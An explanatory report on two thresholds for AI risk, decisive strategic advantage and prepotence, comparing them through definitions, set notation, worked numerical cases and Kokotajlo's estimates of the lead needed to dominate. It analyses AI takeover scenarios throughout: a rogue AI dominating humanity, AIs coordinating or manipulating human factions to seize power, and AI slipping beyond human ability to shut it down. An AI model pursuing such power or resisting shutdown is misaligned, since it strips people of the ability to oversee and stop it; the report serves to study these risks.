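# Decisive Strategic Advantage and Prepotence as Thresholds for AI Risk

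## What do "decisive strategic advantage" and "prepotence" mean?

In the study of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), decisive strategic advantage and prepotence both describe a level of power that others can no longer effectively resist. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) when its lead over its rivals is large enough for it to dominate the world. An AI technology is prepotent when deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no existing group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try.

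Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined the DSA in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI researchers Critch and Krueger introduced prepotence in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The concepts measure power against different groups: rival actors for a DSA, and all humans together for prepotence. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review covering 69 terms for advanced AI, classes the DSA among strategic and military capabilities and prepotent AI among extremely hazardous ones.

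### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's idea of a DSA comes from a question about a race between several projects to build a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Will the first to succeed get far enough ahead to dictate the future, or will several succeed close together and hold one another in check? His first answer depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has begun. If it lasts decades, many projects can advance together without any of them gaining an overwhelming lead. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to decide the outcome a DSA, which he defines in chapter 5 as a level of "technological and other advantages"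 sufficient for a project to "achieve complete world domination".

Bostrom described the idea before the book, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), where he considered a state, an elite group or an individual gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. His examples of such technology were superintelligence and advanced molecular nanotechnology, which means engineering materials and machines at the scale of molecules. So the concept does not depend on AI, and the holder of a DSA may be a government, a company, a person or a machine. The advantage also need not be military. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mostly discusses the DSA as the military goal of a nation racing to superintelligence, but it raises the possibility that a project could gain one through propaganda and persuasion alone.

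A DSA is always relative to the opposition. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, interprets the definition as describing a contest among intelligent systems, namely human beings, governments, computers, and emulated brains (human minds copied into software). A contestant that is sufficiently intelligent relative to the others gains the power to determine the fate of the world. The critique also objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. The objection is fair when applied to forecasting, because without a measure of intelligence no one can say how large a lead would be decisive. It is weaker against the definition itself, which refers to what an actor could achieve, whether or not anyone can measure intelligence.

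Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage also depends on what other technology exists. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since a ruler of the world might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. For example, a state that could destroy its enemies with missiles does not rule them if they can destroy it in return. Some writers use a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, for actors that could wreck human society but not govern it.

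*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) attempts a more exact definition, in which a DSA means having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. As in game theory, the leading side has a reply to each move that preserves its lead. This is clearer than "world domination" but not equivalent to it. A country with a perfect defence but no means of acting abroad could counter every attack and still dominate nobody. In another respect the definition is stricter than Bostrom's, because one move without a countermeasure is enough to rule out a DSA, even if no opponent would ever think of making that move. The rest of this report uses DSA in Bostrom's broader sense, which is more common.

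### From advantage to singleton

Having a DSA is different from ruling the world. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for the latter, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He says its powers include the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

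Besides a dictatorship, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible and enforces a few background rules. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, provided that it coordinates behaviour at the level of world society. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A singleton may therefore be good, bad or neutral, though a bad one lacks the usual remedies because there is no neighbouring state to intervene, take in emigrants or offer a better example. The concept's breadth makes the term less precise, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives "singleton" as an example of a term that is quite vague.

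An actor with a DSA could use it to disable its competitors and create a singleton, but it could also choose not to. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article drawn from his chapter, describes the two options the United States had at the time. It could have threatened a first strike against the Soviet nuclear programme, and carried it out if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for a policy of this kind. Or it could have used its monopoly to bargain for international control of nuclear technology. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was a version of the second option, and after Stalin rejected it, the United States still did not impose its rule by force.

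The case is only suggestive. Bostrom writes that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage, or have been in a position to achieve one, and being able to destroy Soviet industry would not by itself have enabled it to govern the world. But the case does show why the definition has to refer to an ability. If only those who actually took over counted as having a DSA, the term could not be used to warn of a takeover before it happened.

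Bostrom gives several reasons why human groups might hold back:

- People and states rarely gamble everything they have for a chance at much more.
- Many follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the gain.
- The results of an unprecedented power grab are hard to foresee.
- The human, moral and economic costs of conquest can be enormous.
- Conspirators must also fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can afterwards do the same to the remaining twenty-five.

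He doubts that these restraints would bind a superintelligent AI. It might have goals for which more resources are always better, foresee the consequences more clearly, and have superior technology that lets it take over with fewer losses. He argues that it would also have no fellow conspirators to fear, but this assumes the AI is a single unified agent. A takeover by many AI systems with differing aims could run into the same trouble as the sixty conspirators.

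It also matters who holds the advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses a strategy in which a state builds superintelligence to gain a DSA for itself. The paper rejects this strategy and warns that advanced AI systems, unlike earlier technologies, will probably have goals of their own. A government could then believe that it has a DSA when the system it built is actually the one in a position to dominate.

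### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger wrote *ARCHES* to examine how technical AI research might lower the risk of human extinction. They wanted a concept that would remain useful even if the methods for building AI changed. The term they chose, "prepotent," is an English word meaning very powerful or predominant. Related words in several Romance languages also mean arrogant or despotic, which is narrower than Critch and Krueger intend.

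In their definition, an AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". Its impact must be at least as great as that of everything humans have done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A system that took over a country's banks or caused a very bad epidemic would not meet this threshold. The transformation can be good or bad, so one that most people welcomed could qualify.

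The unstoppability clause requires that no collective of humans existing at the time could reverse or stop the transformation, even if every member suddenly agreed that this should happen. This requirement, which may be called the unanimity condition, distinguishes lacking the means to stop something from failing to act together. Carbon emissions, which Critch and Krueger mention elsewhere as a case of countries following local incentives, continue because people fail to act together. If everyone alive agreed tomorrow to stop burning fuel, emissions from fuel would end, though the consequences would be terrible. Likewise, an AI technology that persists only because governments and firms cannot agree to give it up is not prepotent, however harmful it may be.

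This makes prepotence a demanding threshold. The imagined agreement gives people a common will but no new tools or extra time, so they can use only the abilities they have at that moment.

A technology can be prepotent even if people can redirect the change it causes, provided they cannot stop it. Critch and Krueger accept that humanity might retain some ability to channel the impact of a prepotent technology after its deployment. For example, if nobody could halt a network of automated mines and factories spreading across the world, it would be prepotent even if people could persuade or force it to leave one continent alone.

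By "AI system" the authors mean "any collection of one or more automated decision-making units". They do not assume that the units cooperate, or that the people who made them did. The term covers both single programs and "societies of machines". In one of their examples, development group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm, acquires the ability and becomes prepotent, though neither group alone had produced a prepotent AI.

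This broad definition leaves some ambiguities. A "system" can often be either a single product or many interacting products, and whether it is prepotent may depend on where the boundary is drawn. Critch and Krueger remark that both views may be useful. They also leave open what it means for a system to "bring about" a result. If one AI system builds another that makes the planet uninhabitable, it is unclear whether the first has brought that about.

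### Transformative, prepotent and misaligned prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as the middle of three nested categories. The widest is transformative AI, a term they take from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. It means AI with effects as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which roughly corresponds to the impact clause in the definition of prepotence. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that humans cannot stop. The narrowest category is misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, whose deployment would create conditions the human species could not survive.

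A scenario from *ARCHES* about autonomous corporations, firms that run without human staff or managers, can illustrate all three. Suppose such firms take over most of the world's finance, manufacturing and supply chains, changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but still depend on people for raw materials. This is transformative AI, but people could stop the firms if they agreed to withhold the materials.

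Suppose the corporations then expand into mining, oil drilling and forestry until they can sustain and grow their economy without any human contribution. Humans would lose their leverage as trading partners. If they also had no other way to stop the expansion, the machine economy as a whole would be prepotent, even if no single firm in it was. Humans might still survive if, for instance, the leading corporations coordinated to protect the environment and provide people with something like social assistance. If instead the corporations' waste or use of resources made the Earth uninhabitable for humans, the machine economy would be MPAI.

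A technology can move between these categories after its release, so Critch and Krueger use "prepotent AI deployment event" for both the release of a prepotent technology and the moment when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. A technology could even become prepotent without changing, for example if a war destroyed resources or coordination that humanity needed to control or survive the technology.

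"Misaligned" has a much narrower meaning here than in most writing on AI, where it usually describes a system that does not act according to the values of the people it is meant to serve. Critch and Krueger define it in terms of human survival because people can agree on that more easily than on what makes a good future. A prepotent AI that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would not be MPAI. Neither would one that led to human extinction if people could have saved themselves at every step but never did. They acknowledge that a different threshold might make sense in other contexts, and suggest calling MPAI "unsurvivable AI" in that case. By their definitions, any unsurvivable AI is also prepotent.

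Critch and Krueger also argue that much prepotent AI would be MPAI unless people took great care. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, whereas machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most large transformations of the planet would leave at least one of these human needs unmet. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would most likely be unfit for human life. The comparison is weaker for systems that people build, since developers do not pick them at random. They concede this, saying that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they do not estimate how much would be enough.

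### Why Critch and Krueger did not start from superintelligence

By 2020, "superintelligence" was a familiar starting point for arguments about extinction. Bostrom had described it in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creative work in science, wise judgment and dealing with other people. Critch and Krueger agree that such an intellect seems physically possible and plausibly dangerous, but they object that the description includes abilities a dangerous technology would not need. A virus can destroy an organism without being more intelligent than it. An AI might similarly become unstoppable through one or a few capabilities, such as very fast self-replication, autonomous science or skill at manipulating people.

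Critch and Krueger's second reason was to avoid assuming that AI systems behave somewhat like rational agents, choosing means to an end. Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would be unstoppable relies in part on the instrumental convergence thesis, which makes this assumption. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources. But a crowd of trading programs and automated factories, for example, may have no common goal and still transform the planet.

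In his summary of the report, Critch calls prepotence a property "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence" but still enough to pose a substantial existential risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Prepotence is weaker in that it requires less breadth of mind, but a human-level AI isn't necessarily prepotent. This is because prepotence describes the balance of power between a technology and the people who might want to stop it, rather than the technology's intelligence. A program with all the abilities of a good engineer, running on one computer that anybody could unplug, would be human-level and easy to stop.

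DSA and prepotence are both relevant to three dangers, which differ in who or what holds power. In an AI takeover, one or more misaligned AI systems seize power over humanity against human wishes. In human-enabled power concentration, a person or small group uses obedient AI to gain extreme power over everyone else. In multipolar scenarios, several AI systems, firms or states have comparable power and none dominates, but their competition causes harm that none of them intended.

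## Does reaching one threshold mean reaching the other?

Reaching one threshold does not guarantee reaching the other. In the best-known scenario, where a single superintelligent AI faces only humans, an AI with a DSA will usually also be prepotent. But a person who rules the world through an obedient AI has a DSA even though the AI is not prepotent, because that person can still switch it off. A group of rival AI systems can be prepotent even though none of them has a DSA, because each prevents the others from gaining one.

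A DSA requires enough power to beat whatever alliance of rivals forms, because an actor that could defeat each rival separately but would lose to an alliance of them could not achieve "complete world domination". It is therefore too simple to say that a DSA is power over one's rivals and prepotence is power over everybody. The singleton that Bostrom describes must also be safe from internal threats, so a government whose own officers could overthrow it would not qualify even if it had defeated its foreign rivals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, gives a similar standard for the "superpowers" an AI might use to take control, such as hacking, strategizing and social manipulation. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

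Both concepts compare the holder with its combined opponents, but they differ in who those opponents are. Rival AI systems count as opponents for a DSA but not for prepotence. The people who control the AI count as opponents for prepotence, but not for a DSA that they hold themselves.

### The definitions compared

| Feature | Decisive strategic advantage | Prepotence |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what has it | An actor, such as a state, firm, person or AI | An AI technology, which may consist of many separate systems |
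| Comparison group | All other actors, both humans and AI systems | All humans, including the AI's owners and operators |
| Ability or effect | What the actor could do, whether or not it ever does | What deploying the technology would do to the Earth |
| What it takes | Dominating the world | Transforming the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humans cannot stop or reverse |
| Unified agent | Required, though a group can qualify if it can act as one | Not required |
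| Coordination among opponents | At least as much as they could manage in practice | Complete, since everyone suddenly agrees |

Whether an actor has a DSA can depend on how broadly one defines the actor. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter on the DSA, one participant suggested that the Manhattan Project may have gained a DSA by building the first atom bombs. KatjaGrace replied that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group involved would have found it hard to dominate the world that way. So a country can have a DSA even if the laboratory that produced the weapon does not.

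Counting AI systems raises the same problem, because a thousand copies of one program might be one actor or a thousand. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, an essay on AI takeover, roughly treats copies as a single agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcomes in the world. It treats copies as separate agents if each cares only about what happens to itself, and does the same for systems from different companies that happen to have similar goals. Whether anyone has a DSA can therefore depend on what the copies want. Whether a technology is prepotent does not depend on this, because its parts need not share any goal.

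The last row of the table matters when opponents are divided. The participant who brought up the Manhattan Project in KatjaGrace's discussion also offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a DSA, since a few hundred men had twice defeated states of millions. Others replied that the Spanish had help from diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and from the many local rebels who joined them. If the rebels and the empires had united against the Spanish from the start, they might well have driven them out.

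The Spanish may thus have had something like a regional DSA, given how divided their opponents were. But they would probably have failed a regional version of the unanimity condition, which supposes that everyone in the region agrees to resist. An AI could exploit human divisions in the same way. One commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or secretly manipulating events.

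### The conditions in set notation

Let H be the set of all humans, A the set of all AI systems, and N = H ∪ A the set of all actors. States and firms are groups of humans together with the AI systems they control. For an actor i, the expression N \ {i} means everyone except i. The two conditions are then:

- **DSA:** actor i could dominate the world against every coalition C ⊆ N \ {i}.
- **Prepotence:** deploying the AI technology X ⊆ A would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no coalition C ⊆ H could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all its members agreed to.

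An AI that obeys someone counts as part of that person's side. If i controls an AI, that AI is therefore not part of the opposition to i. Likewise, a human coalition's abilities include those of any AI its members can command.

This is a strict version of DSA because it includes coalitions that would never form. A looser version would include only coalitions that could form in time to matter, and under it the Spanish might have had a DSA. Bostrom's short definition does not settle which version is correct, though his standard for superpowers suggests the strict one.

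For prepotence, it is enough to check the largest coalition, H. If all humans agreed, they could do anything a smaller group could do, since the others could stay out of the way.

Now suppose there is only one powerful AI, a, and it obeys nobody. Its opponents, N \ {a}, are then the same set as H. If a could dominate the world against all of humanity, humanity could not stop it, and its rule would very probably transform the Earth on the scale that prepotence requires. The two concepts therefore nearly coincide in stories about a single rogue AI. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* uses the term DSA in this way, as an advantage over humanity that lets an AI kill or disempower all humans if it tries.

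Even for a lone AI, the two thresholds do not match exactly. The AI might be able to dominate the world but never do so. Or it might transform the world without dominating it, for example by launching an attack that destroyed both human civilization and the AI. Such an AI could be prepotent because the destruction would be so large and irreversible.

Neither condition implies the other if there are several powerful AI systems or if humans control some of them. Rival systems can prevent any one AI from dominating even when humans have no way to stop them. A human controller can also stop an AI that nobody else could resist.

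Both conditions also treat success as all or nothing. As *On first critical tries in AI alignment* points out, an attempted takeover would succeed with some probability, so there may be no exact moment when an AI gains a DSA, only a series of systems with increasing chances of success. Human attempts to stop an AI would also succeed only with some probability. An AI with a 60% chance of taking over the world would not have a DSA in the strict sense, but it would still be dangerous.

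### Do an AI's controllers count among the humans who could stop it?

Suppose a ruler dominates the world through an AI that obeys her, and she can switch it off at any time. Nobody else can resist it. Whether this AI is prepotent depends on whether the comparison group of humans includes the ruler.

Taken literally, Critch and Krueger's definition means that the ruler's AI is not prepotent, however oppressive her rule. An AI is prepotent only if no existing collective of humans could stop the transformation it brings about, and the collective of all humans includes the ruler. If everyone suddenly agreed that the AI should stop, she would agree too, and she could switch it off.

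Other passages in *ARCHES* fit this interpretation. Critch and Krueger's examples of human control of AI are shutting a system down, repairing it and dismantling it, and they remark that owners could safely shut down or destroy nearly all present-day machines. They also imagine a military or terrorist organisation that develops an unsurvivable AI in the "misguided hope of controlling it" to threaten its enemies. The hope is presumably misguided because humans, including its makers, cannot stop a technology of this kind.

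The ruler's subjects might object that this distinction doesn't help them. They cannot stop the AI and she will not, so imagining that she agrees with them assumes away the conflict. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't require changing the definition. Critch and Krueger define prepotence "relative to humanity", and one can apply the same test relative to a smaller group. The ruler's AI is prepotent relative to everyone but her (H \ {ruler}), but not relative to humanity as a whole (H).

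The distinction matters because people have different options in each case. While the ruler holds the switch, others can bargain with her, try to win over the people around her, or hope for a better successor. None of that would help against an AI that no human could switch off. The usual route to the ruler's position, an AI-assisted coup, raises further questions about who can resist and when.

The switch also has to stop the transformation, and turning off the AI may not be enough. If the AI had already released machines that copy themselves and spread without further instructions, the machines would carry on after the ruler shut down the AI. The technology as a whole would then be prepotent, even if the AI itself was obedient.

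### Four cases

There are four combinations, depending on whether an actor can dominate the world and whether humans can stop the AI.

A rogue superintelligence with no serious rivals both has a DSA and is prepotent. It could defeat any coalition, including one of all humans, and it would not have to follow anyone's orders.

**A DSA without prepotence.** The ruler with an obedient AI is in this position, and many people who want their own country to build superintelligence first expect something similar. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters predict that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a DSA over all others, and they assume that the operators will be able to control the system. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop,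 but they predict that humanity will lose control. According to the paper, the assumption about control separates the two camps. In the terms used here, they disagree about whether a superintelligence would be prepotent.

**Prepotence without a DSA.** Suppose several AI systems run competing parts of the world's industry and armed forces, and no human can command them or shut them down. Each system is strong enough to prevent the others from ruling, so none has a DSA. If their combined activity transforms the Earth, they are prepotent as a group, as in Critch and Krueger's example of a machine economy that no longer needs people.

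One could reply that the AI systems have a DSA together. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* calls this a "coordination DSA", as opposed to the "unilateral DSA" that a single AI agent has on its own. A set of agents has a coordination DSA if they are able to coordinate and could take over by doing so. The essay argues that avoiding a unilateral DSA may often lead to a coordination DSA. If only agents B, C and D can prevent agent A from taking over, the four of them may well be powerful enough to take over together. But the essay acknowledges that a coordination DSA does not strictly follow, because the agents may have no way to coordinate, for instance if humans monitor all their communication. In that case no actor has a DSA, either alone or with others. The AI systems could still be prepotent, because prepotence does not require them to coordinate.

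AI development reaches **neither threshold** if several firms have AI systems of similar strength and each system obeys its owner, because nobody can dominate and people can still stop the technology. Amadori and colleagues describe the "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over many human tasks without letting one actor prevail over all the others or causing human extinction. Most versions of that future would reach neither threshold. People could still suffer badly in it, for example through wars between the firms' home countries or because competition prevents them from giving up a harmful technology.

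An AI technology may have no owner and still not be prepotent. Critch and Krueger mention the internet as a machine that nobody owns and that is hard to shut down by legitimate means. Yet if everyone alive agreed to end it, they could cut the cables and turn off the servers.

### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the conditions work. Suppose that three AI systems, P, Q and R, have strengths of 40, 35 and 15, and that all humans together, without help from AI, have a strength of 10. A side prevails if its strength exceeds the total strength of everyone against it. Suppose that the AI systems are together transforming the Earth on the scale that prepotence requires.

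P is the strongest, but it faces a combined strength of 35 + 15 + 10 = 60, so it does not have a DSA. Q and R are further from having one. If no owner can command the systems or switch them off, humanity has a strength of 10 against 90, and the three systems are prepotent as a group. If all three obey their owners, an agreement among humans would be enough to stop them, and neither threshold has been reached.

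Now raise P's strength and leave the others unchanged. At 60, P would only match the combined 60 of its opponents. At 80 it would outweigh them. If P obeys an operator, the operator now has a DSA, and P is not prepotent because the operator could switch it off. If P obeys nobody, P itself has the DSA and is prepotent as well. The four cases then look like this:

| | Every AI obeys a human | No AI obeys a human |
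|---|---|---|
| **P has a strength of 40** | Neither | Prepotence without a DSA |
| **P has a strength of 80** | DSA without prepotence | Both |

Moving down the table changes the balance among the actors. Moving across it changes whether humans can control the machines.

Humans might control only some of the systems. If the strengths are 40, 35 and 15, as before, and humans command only P, they would have 50 against 50, a stalemate. Any two of the three systems would be enough, since even the weakest pair, Q and R, would give humans 60 against 40. This assumes that the systems outside human control would fight on the same side. If they stayed divided, humans might defeat them one at a time.

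Being able to switch off an AI is less useful than being able to command it, because switching it off weakens the opposition but does not strengthen the humans. If humans could switch off P and Q but not R, they would still have 10 against 15, so they would need to be able to switch off all three.

The order in which the systems are stopped can matter too. Suppose that P has a strength of 80 and obeys its operator, while Q and R obey nobody. With P, humanity as a whole has 90 against a combined 50 for Q and R, so it can stop all three systems, but only if people use P to defeat Q and R before switching P off. If they switched P off first, they would have only their own 10 against 50.

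Whether an actor has a DSA can depend on how agents are counted. If P and R, at 40 and 15, turned out to be copies of one system with the same goals, they would count as a single actor with a strength of 55 against 45. None of the machines would have become stronger, and humans' ability to stop them would be unchanged.

Adding up strengths on a single scale assumes that allies combine their strength perfectly, which the opponents of the Spanish did not. It also assumes that strength doesn't move from one side to the other. Bostrom lists social manipulation as a superpower partly because an AI could use it to gain support, and an AI that was good at this would take strength from its opponents and add it to its own.

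The scale also uses one number for quite different tasks, such as winning a war, governing a territory and stopping an industrial process. An operator with a strength of 80 might be able to defeat rivals with 60 but still be deterred if they could destroy its cities before losing. Humans with a strength of 10 might stop far stronger machines if the machines all relied on a few power plants that people ran. Human strength could also fall well below 10 if people switched off AI systems that managed the supply of food and electricity.

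### An AI that could dominate but never would

An AI can also have a DSA without being prepotent even if it has no off-switch. A superintelligent AI that could take over the world but would not do so under any circumstances would have a DSA as Bostrom defines it, because his definition refers only to ability. It would not be prepotent, because deploying it would not lead to an unstoppable transformation.

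Some writers would deny that this AI has a DSA. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, argues that a method an actor would never use, even in retaliation, "can hardly count as a DSA". It therefore requires an actor to have both the ability and a "plausible political will" to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The post's example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to use it, but a democratic country would not, so the weapon could give a DSA to the group but not to the country.

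Including willingness in the definition of DSA makes sense for predicting what known governments will do. It is less suitable for AI, because developers may be wrong about what their system would never do. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* explains that once an AI is able to take over, people are relying on its motives rather than on limits to its power. Under a definition that included willingness, developers who wrongly trusted their AI would conclude that it had no DSA and might see no need for further precautions.

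Motives matter for prepotence in a way they do not for Bostrom's DSA. Suppose the well-behaved AI is rebuilding much of the planet with human approval. In one sense people can stop the transformation, because the AI would stop if humanity asked, even though it could refuse.

*ARCHES* distinguishes instruction, which is conveying to an AI what it should do, from control, which is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the normal ways of understanding and instructing the AI fail. Unplugging a machine is a form of control because it overrides any other instruction. People who can only ask the AI to stop have instruction without control. If the AI would always obey, it is not prepotent, because humans can end the transformation by asking. But they can be no more confident that asking will work than they are of the AI's motives.

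The same point applies to the ruler with the obedient AI. If her switch would work even against an AI that resisted, she has the DSA and the AI does not. If the switch works only because the AI does not resist, the AI could dominate her along with everyone else, and she rules only as long as it obeys. The two situations might look identical from the outside.

### When the off-switch changes hands

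The ruler's AI can become prepotent without becoming any more capable. Suppose only she knows the code that stops it, and she dies without passing it on. The AI keeps carrying out her last orders, and no human can now interrupt it. Her death would then be what Critch and Krueger call a "prepotent AI deployment event".

It is less clear who, if anyone, now has the DSA. If the AI is an agent that can plan and act for itself, it has the DSA that used to be hers. If it is a collection of automated weapons and factories following fixed instructions, there may no longer be any actor with a DSA, because the machines would still be unstoppable but would not be carrying out anyone's strategy.

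If she hands the code to a human successor instead, the DSA passes to the successor and the AI does not become prepotent. The same is true if she divides the code among ten ministers who must all agree to use it. Any one of them could refuse, which would make stopping the AI much harder in practice, but under the unanimity condition they all agree. If she gives the AI sole authority over its own shutdown, it becomes prepotent, provided people have no other way to stop it.

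People could also gradually lose the ability to stop AI systems. Amadori and colleagues describe how superintelligent systems might become so enmeshed in infrastructure that people were "hesitant or unable" to shut them down. The difference matters for prepotence, because a society that hesitates to turn off its AI systems for fear of blackouts can still stop them. It loses that ability once the last engineers who know how to shut the systems down have retired, even if nobody notices at the time.

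Control might also spread to more people. Critch and Krueger expect that outsiders would want a share in any very powerful AI system, that its creators might come into conflict over how to use it, and that other groups would have strong reasons to copy it. Any of these could end the original holder's DSA. If the copies escaped human control, the result could be many unstoppable systems, and so prepotence, without anyone holding a DSA.

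### A transformation that humans can steer but not stop

A spreading network of automated factories that people can redirect but not halt is prepotent, but it is doubtful that the network or any actor behind it has a DSA. Bostrom's singleton has effective control over the major features of its domain, whereas here humans might still decide where the network builds, what it makes and how much land it uses. The more of these decisions people control, the weaker the case that anything has a DSA over them.

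Altering a transformation can be hard to distinguish from stopping it. If people could confine the factories to a single desert, most would say that they had stopped the transformation, although the factories were still running. One way to draw the line is to apply the impact clause. If the change that remains after people have done all they can to redirect it is at least as large as everything humanity has done to the Earth, they have only altered the transformation. If it is smaller, they have in effect stopped it, and the technology is not prepotent.

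## How far ahead of its rivals must an actor be to dominate them?

No actor has ever dominated the whole world, so there is no direct evidence of how large a lead that would take. Researchers have estimated the necessary lead from industrial-era wars, growth equations and simulated economies. Their estimates are in different units: years of technological progress, shares of world output, and ratios of income.

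### Thirty years of industrial progress

Kokotajlo (2019) gave the best-known estimate in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a DSA even if takeoff were gradual, or "soft". For the sake of argument, he accepted the forecast of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He was answering people who often cited this forecast and believed that a soft takeoff ruled out a DSA. They expected innovations to spread among many projects through trade and theft, so the leader would always have rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and those rivals could join forces against it.

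Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo rating from chess to compare the military strength of states. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and a player rated 300 points above wins about 85%. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. He also used ratings to compare different periods, putting the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier.

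His evidence was mostly about weapons. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 so obsolete that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Fighter planes with a thirty-year advantage could shoot down older planes until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly defeated large empires in colonial wars, and any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not opposed it. However, no power ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others at once.

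Kokotajlo admits that the ratings are guesses. A 400-point gap would still leave the weaker side about one chance in eleven of winning, so it falls short of a DSA in the strict sense.

He used this to derive the lead an actor would need if technology advanced faster. If it advances *s* times as fast as it did in the industrial era, thirty years of industrial progress takes 30/*s* years. At ten times the speed, a lead of three years would be enough, and at a hundred times, a lead of less than four months would be.

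The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of progress. In Kokotajlo's example scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing their work, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months through leaks, spying and sales. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, which would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast. At Christiano's 10 to 100 times, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and it exceeds 30 years only if progress is more than 60 times as fast.

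### How a project could keep its lead

A common objection was that a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and can use all public ideas plus the ones it has hoarded. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 private ones, and ten rivals each have 50 that no one else has. The leader can then use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,050, even though the rivals together have hoarded five times as many as the leader.

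This only works if the hoard stays private. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because people would still be doing the leaking and spying. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also thought that AI companies could afford not to sell their discoveries for several years, since investors already tolerated long periods of losses. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had a whole economy to guard, whereas an AI project is a single organisation.

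Rivals might pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replied that this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people working face to face. He added that a successful coalition is itself a kind of project, so one project could still end up with a DSA. This second reply gives a reason to think that some actor could dominate, but that actor would not be the front-runner if the coalition were stronger.

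One reader objected that military strength depends on surroundings. The Germany of 1939 relied on foreign trade for fuel and other supplies, which the industry of 1910 could not have provided in the same quantity or quality, so its tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy failed and then used the industry there, but later conceded that the reader might be right. The reader also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, a country whose serious weapons came mainly from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States had an enormous technological advantage, but the invasion still ended in political defeat.

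The objection applies to AI projects too. A company with the best models may depend on chips, electricity and factories that belong to others, and its lead in research would help it less if the owners cut it off.

### Why a lead in time shrinks

In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology today. But he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time, and had wrongly thought that the front-runner had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years while progress accelerated.

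The two measures are related in a simple way:

time lead = lead in ideas ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

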